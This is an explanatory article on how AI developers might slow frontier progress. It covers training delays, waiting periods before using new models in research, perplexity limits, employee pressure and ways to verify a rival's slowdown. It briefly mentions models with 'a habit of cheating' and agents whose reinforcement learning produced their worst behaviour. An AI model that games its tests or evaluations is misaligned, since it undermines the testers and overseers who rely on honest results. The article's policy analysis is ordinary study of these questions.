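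The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. The training run starts six weeks late, but this delays the research behind it very little because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. The model they start training in January should therefore be better than the one they would have started in November.

Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

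Forecasters expect the waiting period to slow progress more than the training delay. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up 14-day waits throughout a period of rapid progress, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from Lifland's group to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

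Some critics think this is far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, which he considers optimistic, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks.

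These estimates concern the arrival of more powerful AI, so they are little help in judging whether a particular model gets a proper test. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, a safety team that might otherwise have three days with a finished model could have two weeks to look for bad behaviour before the model starts helping to build its successor. But Anthropic has promised only to keep the model out of that research, and the rule doesn't prevent it from selling the model to customers on the first day.

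### Employees who want to slow down

A developer's staff can resist a launch by objecting, speaking publicly or leaving. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so executives have a commercial reason to listen. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the summer pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, among others.

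Amodei thinks recruitment can also push companies towards caution. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Recruitment can have this effect only for practices that candidates can see and compare, and they can seldom see and compare how long safety tests last.

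Many employees doubt that their objections will be enough to hold back a release. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Some sources wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

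An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the training delay and said the company might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us". The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, neither reply fully answers their concerns, because both companies were promising that executives would use good judgement, which these employees doubted.

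### Why one developer's delay may achieve little

Suppose Anthropic is due to finish a model with a dangerous ability on 1 March, and OpenAI a similar one on 15 March. If only Anthropic waits six weeks, the ability becomes available two weeks later, because OpenAI releases its model first. If both wait six weeks, it becomes available six weeks later. The closer the competitors are, the less the world gains when one company waits alone, while that company loses as much or more by waiting.

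A developer that delays a release alone can still prevent harm that only its own model would cause. If Anthropic's model had a fault that OpenAI's lacked, spending six weeks to find and fix it would protect people whatever OpenAI did. Most of the problems testers look for, such as weak refusals or a habit of cheating, vary from one model to another. The argument against delaying alone is therefore much weaker when the purpose is to test one model properly than when it is to slow the whole field.

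*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. It described intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma and reported a fear among companies and officials that China would take the lead if American developers slowed down.

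Lifland sees competition with China as a reason for a much larger slowdown. His group thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the US would need an agreement with China. The group wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He still favours international coordination, along with limits on exporting advanced chips to China.

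### Proposals for shared limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that the limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested a measure called perplexity, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

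Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If it gave each correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had chosen at random among four options. If it gave one correct token 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity would also be 4, because the calculation uses the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities (√(2 × 8) = 4). Lower perplexity means better predictions and, in general, a more capable model.

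A limit on perplexity is attractive in practice because perplexity is a single number that a developer can measure early in training, long before launch. The companies could agree, for example, that none of them would go below a certain perplexity on a shared set of texts without first showing an independent body that its safeguards worked. They would need texts that no model had seen in training, and they would have to adjust for differences in how their models divide text into tokens, since longer tokens are harder to predict.

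Anthropic responded on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. That would be unfortunate, because both companies have blamed reinforcement learning for some of their agents' worst behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, welcomed the exchange of figures but thought perplexity should be only one of several measures.

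Lifland prefers to cap the computing power each company may use for AI research. Amodei's approach would instead block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A cap avoids arguments about whether a particular model is safe enough, but it slows harmless research and does not reward developers for testing their models well.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

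An agreement to slow down is useful only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping to it. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the news of a pause on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the next stage, which would make the delay a normal part of its schedule. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception, but neither reader could check what Anthropic had done.

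A training run is hard to observe from outside because a data centre uses power whether its chips are training a model, running experiments or answering customers. A company could honestly report that it had stopped one large run while making just as much progress through smaller ones. It could also describe a delay caused by a technical problem as a safety measure. Testing is even harder to verify, because an outsider would need to know both how long testers had the model and whether they used the time well.

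Anthropic recognised this problem in June, when it called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. It cited arms-control treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model and said that developers would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine and expected Amodei to keep going at full speed. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, and this counts in its favour, although the delay was only for weeks. A slowdown in AI development would also be harder to verify in one respect than compliance with the missile treaties, because inspectors could count missiles and launchers.

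Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, since such agreements usually hurt customers. This may be why Anthropic asked in September for a mechanism that was "lawful" as well as verifiable. A government could remove this obstacle by setting the limits itself or by exempting safety agreements from the usual rules.

The most promising check so far is Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators in AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, so they could see what a company was training and whether its safety practices worked as described. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages similar steps across the industry. The evaluators could also record when testers received each model and whether anyone cut a test short to meet a launch date. But the arrangement is still voluntary,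 and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of companies deciding case by case.
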